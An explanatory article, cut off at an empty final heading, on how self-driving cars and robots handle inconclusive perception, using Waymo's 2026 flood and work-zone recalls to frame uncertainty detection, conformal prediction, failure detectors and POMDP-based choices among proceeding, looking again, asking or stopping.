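# How robots and self-driving vehicles should act when their perception is inconclusive

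## What the agent faces and the four things it can do

Robots and self-driving vehicles choose their movements using data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and other sensors. Those data often fit more than one state of the world. A cardboard box in the road, for example, looks the same whether it is empty or full of bricks. Perception is inconclusive when the right action depends on which state is the real one and the data don't show which it is. The machine still has to choose an action, and waiting counts as one.

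On 20 April 2026, heavy rain flooded part of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. An empty driverless car belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached the water. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove in. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, 2026). No one was injured.

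Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that is potentially impassable. The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect, as one would expect of cars that run the same software.

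Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day. As far as the filing shows, the remedy changed where and when the cars could drive, but not how the software responds to water. Weather-related controls and altered maps now keep the cars off faster roads when the risk of flooding is high. Waymo thus narrowed the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the system.

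Such a restriction moves the decision from the car to whoever watches the weather, so it can be no better than the forecast. On 20 May another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta. The storm had flooded streets there before the National Weather Service issued any warning, watch or advisory, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that San Antonio had been without it since late April. Service resumed in all the paused cities before the end of May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported.

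Waymo was still developing a final remedy on 11 May, the date of NHTSA's letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The letter requires the company to describe the remedy in an amended report, which it may have filed since. In late November, Waymo was still dealing with heavy rain by taking cars off the road. It agreed to pause service in San Francisco ahead of a storm, as St. Clair reported in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026).

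### Failing to perceive and deciding badly

Waymo's word "potentially" indicates that the software registered that the lane might be impassable, and it responded by slowing down. On the face of it, then, the fault in San Antonio was a bad decision under acknowledged doubt, rather than a failure to perceive the hazard. Slowing down is a sensible response to many doubts because it shortens the braking distance and gives the sensors longer to work. But it only helps if the car does something with the extra time, and a car can still float at low speed.

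The reason the software kept driving is not public. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The Next Web attributed the event to a decision system with "no hard-stop condition" for water. That would fit the facts, but nothing in the filing confirms it. At least two other explanations also fit. The software may have underestimated the probability of deep water, or it may have estimated that probability reasonably but given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped in a 40 mph lane. The defect is confined to higher-speed roads, which weakly supports the last explanation.

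Those two explanations differ over what roboticists call the belief: the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has sensed so far. The term implies nothing about a mind. A belief is a set of numbers that add up to one, and the agent revises them as data come in. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software starts at 70% for shallow water and 30% for deep, and that the car ahead then drives through safely. Say that cars get through shallow water 95% of the time and through deep water 20% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure:

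- shallow: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665
- deep: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060

Shallow water's share of the total is 0.665 / 0.725, or about 92%. Whether the car should drive on despite the remaining 8% depends on how much worse it is to flood the car than to block the lane. A system can therefore go wrong in its belief or in how it acts on that belief. Fixing the belief takes better sensing or better-trained perception, while fixing the action takes a different decision rule.

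Public records seldom separate the two faults clearly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones because they did not recognize the signs, which is a failure to perceive. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

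New software addressed each fault by improving the recognition of construction zones and raising their priority relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that it may be in such a zone, a rule written specifically for uncertainty. Slowing makes more sense here than it did in San Antonio, because the danger to road workers increases with the car's speed, whereas the danger of floodwater depends mostly on its depth.

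Every driverless Waymo car capable of freeway trips had the new software by 29 June, but closed-lane incidents still occurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled the entire driverless fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles.

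### Why perception stays inconclusive

Researchers divide uncertainty into reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty, which shrinks with more data or a better view, and irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which remains however the agent looks. Uncertainty about the depth of standing water is reducible, since a closer look or a survey of the road's low points would narrow it down. Whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out in the next two seconds is largely irreducible, because even a sharper camera can't show a decision the pedestrian hasn't made yet. Looking again is therefore worthwhile only when it could reduce the uncertainty.

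The doubt can have several sources. The most familiar is occlusion, in which an object blocks a sensor's view of the region behind it. For example, a parked van blocks the view of the pavement behind it, where a child may or may not be standing. This can happen even when every sensor is working perfectly. Further processing of the same image will not reveal the hidden area, but a change of position might.

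Heavy rain degrades what the sensor records. Drops on a camera lens smear the image, so a dark shape ahead could be a person or a post. The region is in view but the data are poor, and moving a metre to the left does not help because the drops stay on the lens.

Software may also mishandle clear data that shows an unfamiliar object or arrangement of objects. Two Waymo cars in Phoenix separately struck the same improperly towed vehicle, which led to a recall of 444 cars, according to The Next Web. Robotaxis encounter vehicles constantly but rarely see one towed badly. The second collision also shows that a gap in shared software, unlike one driver's lapse of attention, can cause the same mistake in more than one car.

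Other scenes remain unclear even when the software has identified every object in them. A traffic signal with no lights on is easy to recognize, but it is less obvious what it requires of a driver and what other drivers will think it requires. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car occasionally requests a "confirmation check" before it goes, as the company explained in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

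A police officer who waves traffic through a junction is harder still. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet over this as well, because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, Rivers reported. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the software has to work out, among other things, whether the person waving is really an officer and what to do if the directed route leads onto a highway where the car is not allowed to go. Hogan also describes a Waymo that tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo's sensors may well have tracked the patrol car accurately throughout, in which case the software misinterpreted the weaving.

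Finally, an instruction can fit two objects. Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch the blue cup, and there are two blue cups on the table. Even if the robot has located both to the millimetre, it lacks information about which one the speaker means, and the easiest way to get it is usually to ask.

These causes can occur together. Hogan asks what happens when the car loses sight of the person directing traffic, which would add a hidden region to a scene that was already hard to interpret. Floodwater also combines causes, because it hides the road surface whose height the car would need to know and tends to come with rain that degrades the sensors.

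### The four options

Whatever the cause, the agent can do four things: proceed, look again, ask a human or stop.

Proceeding means continuing the task while the doubt remains, usually with more caution. A car slows down or leaves more room, and a robot hand closes more gently. This typically goes wrong when the hazard is real and the extra caution is not enough, as in San Antonio.

Looking again means gathering more data before committing to an action. The agent might just wait a second for the next set of images, or it might creep forward until it can see behind the van. A robot arm might lift one object to see what is under it. Looking again takes time, and the scene can change in the meantime, as when water rises while a car examines it.

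The agent can ask a human who may know the answer. A household robot can ask the person in the room. A driverless car generally relies on remote assistance, in which a distant human gives advice but, unlike in remote driving, does not take over the steering and braking. Asking usually means waiting for an answer, and the wait grows when many machines ask at once.

This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo told Bloomberg that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. But Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes a *San Francisco Chronicle* report that some 1,600 cars stalled because they needed a human's confirmation before crossing, and that hundreds of requests overwhelmed the system. Each request may have been reasonable on its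 own, but they all had the same cause and so arrived together, which is a problem for any system with only enough staff for ordinary days.

Stopping gives up the task, at least for now. A road vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Some risk remains, and how much depends on where and how the vehicle stops. Other robots also face risks when they stop. For example, a drone that halts in mid-air continues to drain its battery.

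For a car, the usual drawback of stopping is that it gets in the way. On the morning of 18 November 2026, a storm in San Francisco flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that were still passable. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it, according to the *Chronicle* report. The Waymo had stopped for water that other cars could cross, and stopping put their drivers at greater risk. In April, by contrast, a Waymo had driven into water that it should have stopped for.

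The same storm shows what happens when a car makes a cautious choice repeatedly. Barmann reports that a passenger, Edward Frazer, spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay while it pulled over around ten times at flooded streets. Frazer could no longer get through to the company's support line. Any one of those stops might have been right. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day.

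## Detecting that perception has not settled the question

A system can use these four options only if it detects that its perception is inconclusive. A network that labels images will label every picture, including pictures of things absent from its training data. A robot's policy, the program that turns sensor data into movements, likewise always outputs a next movement. Designers therefore have to add a measure of uncertainty or derive one from numbers the network already computes.

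### Calibrated confidence

The most readily available signal is the set of scores that a classifier assigns to the possible labels. Software scales these scores to add up to one, as probabilities do, but they behave like probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests the calibration of neural networks that take images and instructions and output robot movements. A robot controlled by a calibrated network should succeed in 80% of the trials in which it reports 80% confidence.

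The paper proposes two lightweight corrections for networks that fail the test. A prompt ensemble gives the network the same instruction in several wordings and averages the resulting confidences. Platt scaling fits a curve to past trials that converts raw confidence into an estimated success rate.

Calibration matters because the system uses its probability estimates to compare risks. If the software reports an 8% chance of deep water in situations where the water is deep 30% of the time, even a sound decision rule will send the car in too often.

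A calibrated probability can still be useless. Suppose there is a pedestrian behind 3% of parked vans. Software that reports 3% at every van is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which vans have a pedestrian behind them. Platt scaling doesn't fix this, because it adjusts the probabilities without changing how the cases rank.

### Disagreement between models and between sensors

Another approach is to train an ensemble of networks for the same task, each from a different random starting point, and compare their outputs. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a dark shape is a person. If all five give 50%, the image itself is probably ambiguous, perhaps because of rain on the lens. If two give 95% and three give 20%, the average is still 50%, but the networks probably differ because their training data included too few similar images. This spread suggests reducible uncertainty,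 which more training images of that kind might remove.

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing power of one. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, left ensembles out of their tests of robot failure detectors partly for this reason. If a policy picks its movements partly at random, engineers can do a similar check with a single network by running it many times on the same input and seeing how much the plans vary. This is slow too. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a method called STAC, which draws 256 plans at every step, took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own detector took at most 0.04 seconds.

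*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement using one plan per step. Many policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. The detector measures how far the overlapping parts differ, relative to the speed of the arm. It smooths the result over time because an occasional change of plan is normal, but constant changes suggest that the policy is failing.

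Disagreement between sensors is also a sign that perception is inconclusive. If the radar detects an object 40 metres ahead and the camera software reports an empty lane, at least one is wrong, and the car can slow down before it works out which. Comparing two sensors is most useful when they fail under different conditions. For example, low sun can blind a camera but does not affect radar. But radar also picks up echoes from harmless metal objects, so a car that braked at every conflict would often brake unnecessarily.

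A current US investigation is partly about whether cameras alone are enough. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek, describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which drivers were using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, and glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras. Tesla announced in 2021 that it would drop the forward radar from two of its models, and NHTSA has demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The document's title suggests that radar helped, but nine crashes with no comparison group aren't enough to establish how many of them radar would have prevented.

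### Inputs unlike the training data

A network is less reliable on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs that differ from its training data. Detectors for these inputs usually use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before producing its output. Engineers record these features for the training data and measure how far a new input's features are from the recorded ones.

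Seligmann and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. With features f, training average μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

If a single feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the average, so d² is 9. The same value would not be unusual if the standard deviation were 10.

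In random network distillation, engineers use familiar data to train one network to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The trained network tends to reproduce those outputs poorly on unfamiliar data, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

Novelty does not always mean failure, since a robot may fold a towel of a new colour perfectly well and drop a familiar one. The difference matters especially for general-purpose robots, which are supposed to take on new tasks. Seligmann and colleagues therefore raise an alarm if either the feature distance or the disagreement between plans is too high. With one of their two policies, plan disagreement was clearly the better signal on a task with blocks (0.95 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect), but feature distance was slightly better on a task with a drawer (0.69 against 0.62). The combination scored 0.81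 and 0.68, below the best single signal on each task, but with it the designer does not need to know in advance which signal will work.

### Conformal prediction

All these signals need a threshold, and conformal prediction is a way to set one with a known error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard version. The output is a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the designer chooses. With 99 calibration cases and an error rate e of 10%, it goes as follows:

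1. Hold out 99 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Score each image. A common score is one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − e)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
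4. For a new image, score every possible label in the same way and keep each one that scores at or below the threshold.

Say the 90th smallest score is 0.70. A new image comes in, and the network gives 50% to "person", 35% to "post" and 15% to "bag". The scores are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.85, so the set is person and post. A set with more than one label is a usable signal of doubt, particularly when the labels call for different actions. (A planner called KnowNo has a robot ask for help in that situation.)

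The method works because the correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so the system keeps the label. A bad network's sets still contain the correct label 90% of the time, but they are so large that they are of little use. Too few calibration cases also make the sets too large. With eight cases, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the system has to keep every label.

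The 90% guarantee is an average over cases like the calibration cases, so it may not hold for a particular kind of scene. Suppose 90% of a car's scenes are in daylight and 10% are at night. If the sets contain the right label in 99% of the day scenes and only 9% of the night scenes, the average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90. The guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right label in 91% of night scenes. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score above tends to fall below the target on hard groups of cases and exceed it on easy ones. Designers can calibrate day and night separately, but they need enough night cases and have to think of the grouping beforehand. No method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for each particular scene without further assumptions about the data.

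The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, such as when a threshold calibrated on dry summer roads is used in the first snowfall. The calibration cases should also be independent of each other. Ninety-nine consecutive video frames from one drive show much the same scene, so they provide much less evidence than 99 independent cases.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

For a robot arm, the doubt is often about whether the task is still going well. A runtime failure detector scores each step of a run and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Several recent detectors use conformal prediction on successful runs to set a threshold that varies over the course of the task. The resulting guarantee is that at most a chosen share of successful runs should set off a false alarm. It does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

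Xu and colleagues trained their detectors only on successful runs, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a robot may fail. They tested them on policies that had learned by imitating human demonstrations. On real robots, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots. Guessing would score 50%. The reported figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because they average the best of several detectors in each setting, whereas a designer has to pick one detector before deployment.

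Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions, for example by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula next to it. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most of the detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis. Still, an operator would soon learn to ignore such frequent alarms. Thresholds set from successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but setting them requires already having such runs.

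*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on both failed and successful runs to detect failure from the internal features of a vision-language-action model. The real-robot test covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. Each round of training left out three tasks. Results are the percent chance that a method gives a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one, so 50 is guessing. The detector achieved 86.8 on tasks it had trained on and 64.2 on the others. The best rival method, which measured distances between the same features, achieved about 80 and 60. Methods based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own outputs ranged from 46 to 59, so on this robot the model's raw confidence was almost useless for detecting failure.

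On unfamiliar tasks, successful runs also set off false alarms more often than the chosen rate allowed in three of five benchmarks. The thresholds had been set using familiar tasks, so the assumption behind the guarantee did not hold.

Designers can try to anticipate the change. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration of a SAFE detector. On a real robot, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. The improvement looks less impressive next to their simplest baseline, flagging every run as a failure, which would have scored 0.73 and 0.77.

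An alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to respond. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy's internal features to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the pace of an average successful run. The paper compares this method with other detectors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. The table gives the share of failures each detector had caught by a given point in the run, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

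| Detector | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory of earlier steps (MLP) | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory (LSTM) | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, a large video-based model, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The best detector had caught 37% of the failures by halfway through the run. Detecting a failure at the end is often too late to help, for example when a cup has already fallen. The progress probe needs no failed runs for training, but part of its signal only reflects elapsed time, because any robot that makes no progress falls further behind every second.

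These rates also determine how much the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of failure. If one run in ten fails, a run in which the progress probe has raised no alarm by the halfway point still has about an 8.7% chance of failing. If the run ends without an alarm, the chance is about 4%.

The poor timing comes partly from the labels. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) note in *FailureSpot* that SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the opening seconds when the robot is doing fine. They found that its alarms can come too early or too late as a result. They have people mark the moment when things go wrong, but only in the runs where the detector's predictions are least certain, because marking every run would take too much work. The same labelling may explain why the detector in *SAFE* predicted 40% of the failures on one simulated benchmark after the first step.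 The robot has hardly moved by then, so the detector may have learned which tasks and layouts are difficult.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that aims to raise alarms earlier by looking ahead. One part judges the current camera images, and another predicts the result of the robot's next planned movements before it carries them out. Either part can raise an alarm. In tests against six other detectors on three real tasks, with 40 runs each, the system had the best or joint best balanced accuracy every time. It scored 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, compared with 69%, 89% and 68% for SAFE.

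In simulations by Liu and colleagues, speed traded off against accuracy. One rival method raised its first alarm after 16% of a failed run on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. Another reached 81% on a different policy, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through the run. ReAP's balanced accuracy fell to 68% on unfamiliar tasks. In the real-robot tests, the researchers recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so the results don't show how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

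### Confident errors

The hardest case is a system that is wrong and gives no sign of it. Even a calibrated system is wrong in 1% of the cases where it reports 99% confidence. An ensemble may not help either, because five networks trained on the same data can share a blind spot, and their agreement then looks like evidence. The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway work zones may be an example of this kind of undetected error, at least where the software did not recognize the signs.

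Robot policies have the same problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues had an arm pour coffee beans into a bowl. Beans sometimes spilled even though the arm moved normally, and a few stray beans take up very little of the camera image. Their probe, which monitors the policy's internal features, scored 0.26 on this task, where guessing scores 0.5. They suggest that these features hardly change when beans spill, so the probe would have nothing to detect. The same method scored 0.84 when the probe was trained without this task, and there were only 20 runs, so neither score is strong evidence. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any monitor that depends on the policy's own features.

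An independent source of information can catch some of these errors, but how many depends on whether the sources fail together. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles, again with invented figures. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 times. But if half of each sensor's misses occur in the worst 1% of weather, when each independently misses half of all obstacles, both fail together about once in 400 times, even though each still misses about 1% overall. Specifications that multiply the two error rates can therefore greatly underestimate how often both sensors fail. The second sensor also has to measure the property that is in doubt. Radar can confirm that there is an object beside the road, but it can't read the words on a ramp-closure sign.

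A map can help detect perception errors because it doesn't depend on what the car perceives at the moment. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera software finds none, the mismatch is a reason to slow down. Maps are least reliable for temporary changes, such as road works and floods, unless someone updates them in time.

A separate monitor is only partly independent of the policy it checks. The image-based half of ReAP doesn't use the policy's internal features, so it can detect a dropped plate even when those features don't change. But it uses the same cameras, and it learned to recognize failure from earlier failures of the same policy. Dirt on a lens could mislead both, and the monitor might miss a new kind of failure. Only precautions that are always in place can protect against errors that no detector catches, such as driving slowly past every school whether or not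 the software has detected a child.

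## Weighing the four options against each other

Once the software has registered a doubt, it has to choose between proceeding, looking again, asking and stopping. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. For each option a, take its cost c(s, a) in each possible state s, multiply by the probability b(s) that the belief gives to that state, and add up the results:

expected cost of a = Σ b(s) × c(s, a)

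The agent takes the option with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a car reaches a flooded road and its software estimates a 20% chance that the water is deep. The penalties in this example are invented.

| | Deep water (20%) | Shallow water (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Detour | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The car should detour, even though the water is probably shallow. Driving on would be better only if the probability of deep water were below 3% (30 divided by 1,000). Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be in any unit. The car that drove into the flood in San Antonio may have followed the same rule with a lower probability of deep water or different costs.

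### What an answer is worth

Asking a human about the water helps only if the answer could change what the car does next. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard quantified this benefit by imagining a clairvoyant who reveals the true state before the decision. The value of perfect information is how much this knowledge lowers the expected loss from the best decision.

If the car knew the water's depth, it would detour when the water is deep and drive on when it is shallow, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6. Without that knowledge, its lowest expected loss is 30, so perfect information is worth 24. No other information about the depth can be worth more. If the delay in reaching a human adds more than 24 to the loss, the car shouldn't ask, however good the human's judgment is.

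Remote human assistants make mistakes. Suppose one recognizes deep water 95% of the time but mistakes shallow water for deep 10% of the time.

- The answer is "deep" with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27. The probability of deep water rises to 0.19 / 0.27, or 70%, and the car detours at a cost of 30.
- The answer is "shallow" with probability 0.73. The probability of deep water falls to 0.01 / 0.73, or 1.4%, and the car drives on at an expected cost of 13.7.

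The average is 0.27 × 30 + 0.73 × 13.7, or about 18.1. This imperfect information is therefore worth about 11.9, minus the loss from waiting for it. If each minute of waiting adds a loss of 4, the car should ask only when it expects an answer within three minutes.

If the assistant recognizes deep water only 80% of the time, the probability of deep water after the answer "shallow" is still 0.04 / 0.76, or 5.3%, and driving on would have an expected cost of 53. The car should detour whatever the answer, so asking doesn't help even if the reply is instant. With these costs, the assistant is useful only if it recognizes at least 89% of deep water.

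The value of asking also depends on the alternatives, so a company can't judge its remote assistance by accuracy alone. Suppose the road behind has flooded too, so the car can't detour, and stopping in the lane carries a loss of 100. The 80% assistant is now useful, because the car drives on after "shallow" (a loss of 53) and stops after "deep" (100), for an average of 64. Asking is therefore worth 36, the difference between 100 and 64.

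The value of looking again is calculated the same way, using the camera's error rates instead of the assistant's. Those rates overstate the value of a second image if it is taken through the same raindrops on the lens.

### Planning several steps ahead

Often the agent faces a sequence of choices. A car could look, creep forward, look again and then ask, while the scene changes around it. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into AI. It has these parts:

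- the possible states of the world
- the actions available to the agent
- for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state
- the possible observations, and how probable each one is in each state after each action
- the cost or reward of each action in each state

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include everything that matters for the future. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a car near an object that may hide a pedestrian. The state in this model includes the car's motion, whether there is a pedestrian, and traits such as how aggressively the pedestrian behaves.

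After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent revises its belief with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for movement:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts the world's new state, the first factor weights each prediction by how well it fits the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike and are equally likely to hold the robot. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, and it doesn't see the goal. That observation rules out the third square, so the belief is now 10% for the first square and 45% each for the second and fourth.

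The value function gives the lowest expected total cost from each belief onwards:

C(b) = min over a of [ Σ b(s) c(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) C(b′) ]

The first sum is the immediate cost, and the second averages the cost of continuing after each possible observation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. For the flooded road, with γ = 1 and a waiting cost of w, the cost of asking is w + 18.1. A planner that minimizes C will ask whenever w is below 11.9, without being told to seek information.

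Kaelbling and colleagues show the same behaviour in a longer problem. An agent faces two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. It loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for opening the other. At a penalty of 1 point, it can also listen for the tiger, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With many steps ahead, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, at which point it is 97% sure. If listening is only 65% reliable, the required margin rises to five. The agent gets no bonus for listening, so listening is worthwhile only because it leads to better choices of door.

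Information moves a belief towards certainty one way or the other, where decisions lead to smaller losses on average. If an agent's model is correct, information can never raise its expected loss, leaving aside any loss from gathering it, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

### A shortcut that misprices information

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut named QMDP. It first works out Q(s, a), the total cost of taking action a in state s when the agent can see the state perfectly. This is a much easier problem. It then averages over the belief:

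Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

However, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that this assumes the state will be fully visible from the next step onwards. Under that assumption, the planner has no reason to take extra actions to gather information, because the information would arrive anyway.

Suppose the car at the flooded road can ask the 95% assistant at a cost of 5, or wait a moment and learn nothing at a cost of 1. QMDP adds the clairvoyant's cost of 6 to both because it assumes the car will know the depth after either action. Asking then totals 11 and waiting 7, so the car waits. Its belief hasn't changed, so it repeats the calculation and keeps waiting. A correct planner would ask at once, at a total cost of 23.1.

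QMDP can choose actions that gather information, but it gives them no credit for being informative. If the car couldn't wait, QMDP would choose to ask, since 11 is less than the 30 for a detour. It would choose to ask the 80% assistant just as readily, even though that assistant's answer is worth nothing. Researchers sometimes describe QMDP as never gathering information, but Hauskrecht points out in a survey of such approximations that this is true only in some problems.

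### What planning costs the computer

Almost no real robot can plan exactly. The exact algorithm in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper became impractical above about 15 states and 15 observations, and Hauskrecht reports that several exact methods failed on a maze with 20 rooms. The difficulty is the number of possible histories of actions and observations. With 5 actions and 10 observations, each step has 50 possible combinations, so ten steps produce about 10¹⁷ histories. Planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is known. With no fixed end, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

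Robots therefore plan approximately as they go. A typical planner draws possible states from the belief, simulates each one forward under various actions and averages the results. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, updates its belief and starts again.

Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, ran up to 60,000 such simulations in parallel on a laptop's graphics processor. In one test, a simulated robot had to cross a grid without knowing where all the obstacles were or which of two gates was open. With the new planner, it reached the goal in 94% of 200 runs, compared with 77% for an earlier parallel planner and 21% for an older sampling planner called POMCP. The new planner scored 10.7 on average with 0.05 seconds of planning per step, while the earlier parallel planner scored 9.3 with a full second. A car at 40 mph travels about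 18 metres in a second and less than one metre in 0.05 seconds, so a speed-up like this could determine whether a road vehicle can use the method, although the test grid was only 13 by 13 squares.

Sampling planners have their own bias against gathering information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that they spend most of their simulations on actions that already seem good, while looking or asking delays the reward. The benefit of looking or asking appears only if a simulation happens to try the right actions afterwards. One remedy is to add a bonus for reducing uncertainty, but this can lead the agent to gather facts that don't matter to the task, such as the colour of the car in front of the flood.

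Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, tested a planner with a bonus of this kind, and it did worst on all three of their simulated problems. Their own planner did best. As it simulates the future, it compares the value of a plan that reacts to observations with the value of one that ignores them, and considers observations only where reacting to them adds enough value. With 5 actions and 10 observations, ignoring observations for ten steps cuts the number of possible histories from about 10¹⁷ to about 10 million. The time saved lets the planner look further ahead. Laouar and colleagues acknowledge that it can go wrong where information is valuable but the search is slow to discover this.

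In *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) calculated part of the belief with formulas and sampled only the rest, which gave better results with fewer samples.

Faster planning doesn't help if the probabilities in the model are wrong, and they are hard to get right when the input is camera images. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) gives the example of a car approaching a traffic light. A full model would need the probability of every possible image of the light, including images where rain blurs the light or something partly blocks it. Designers can instead have a network reduce each image to a few labels with probabilities, but the quality of the plan then depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are.

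### Who sets the costs

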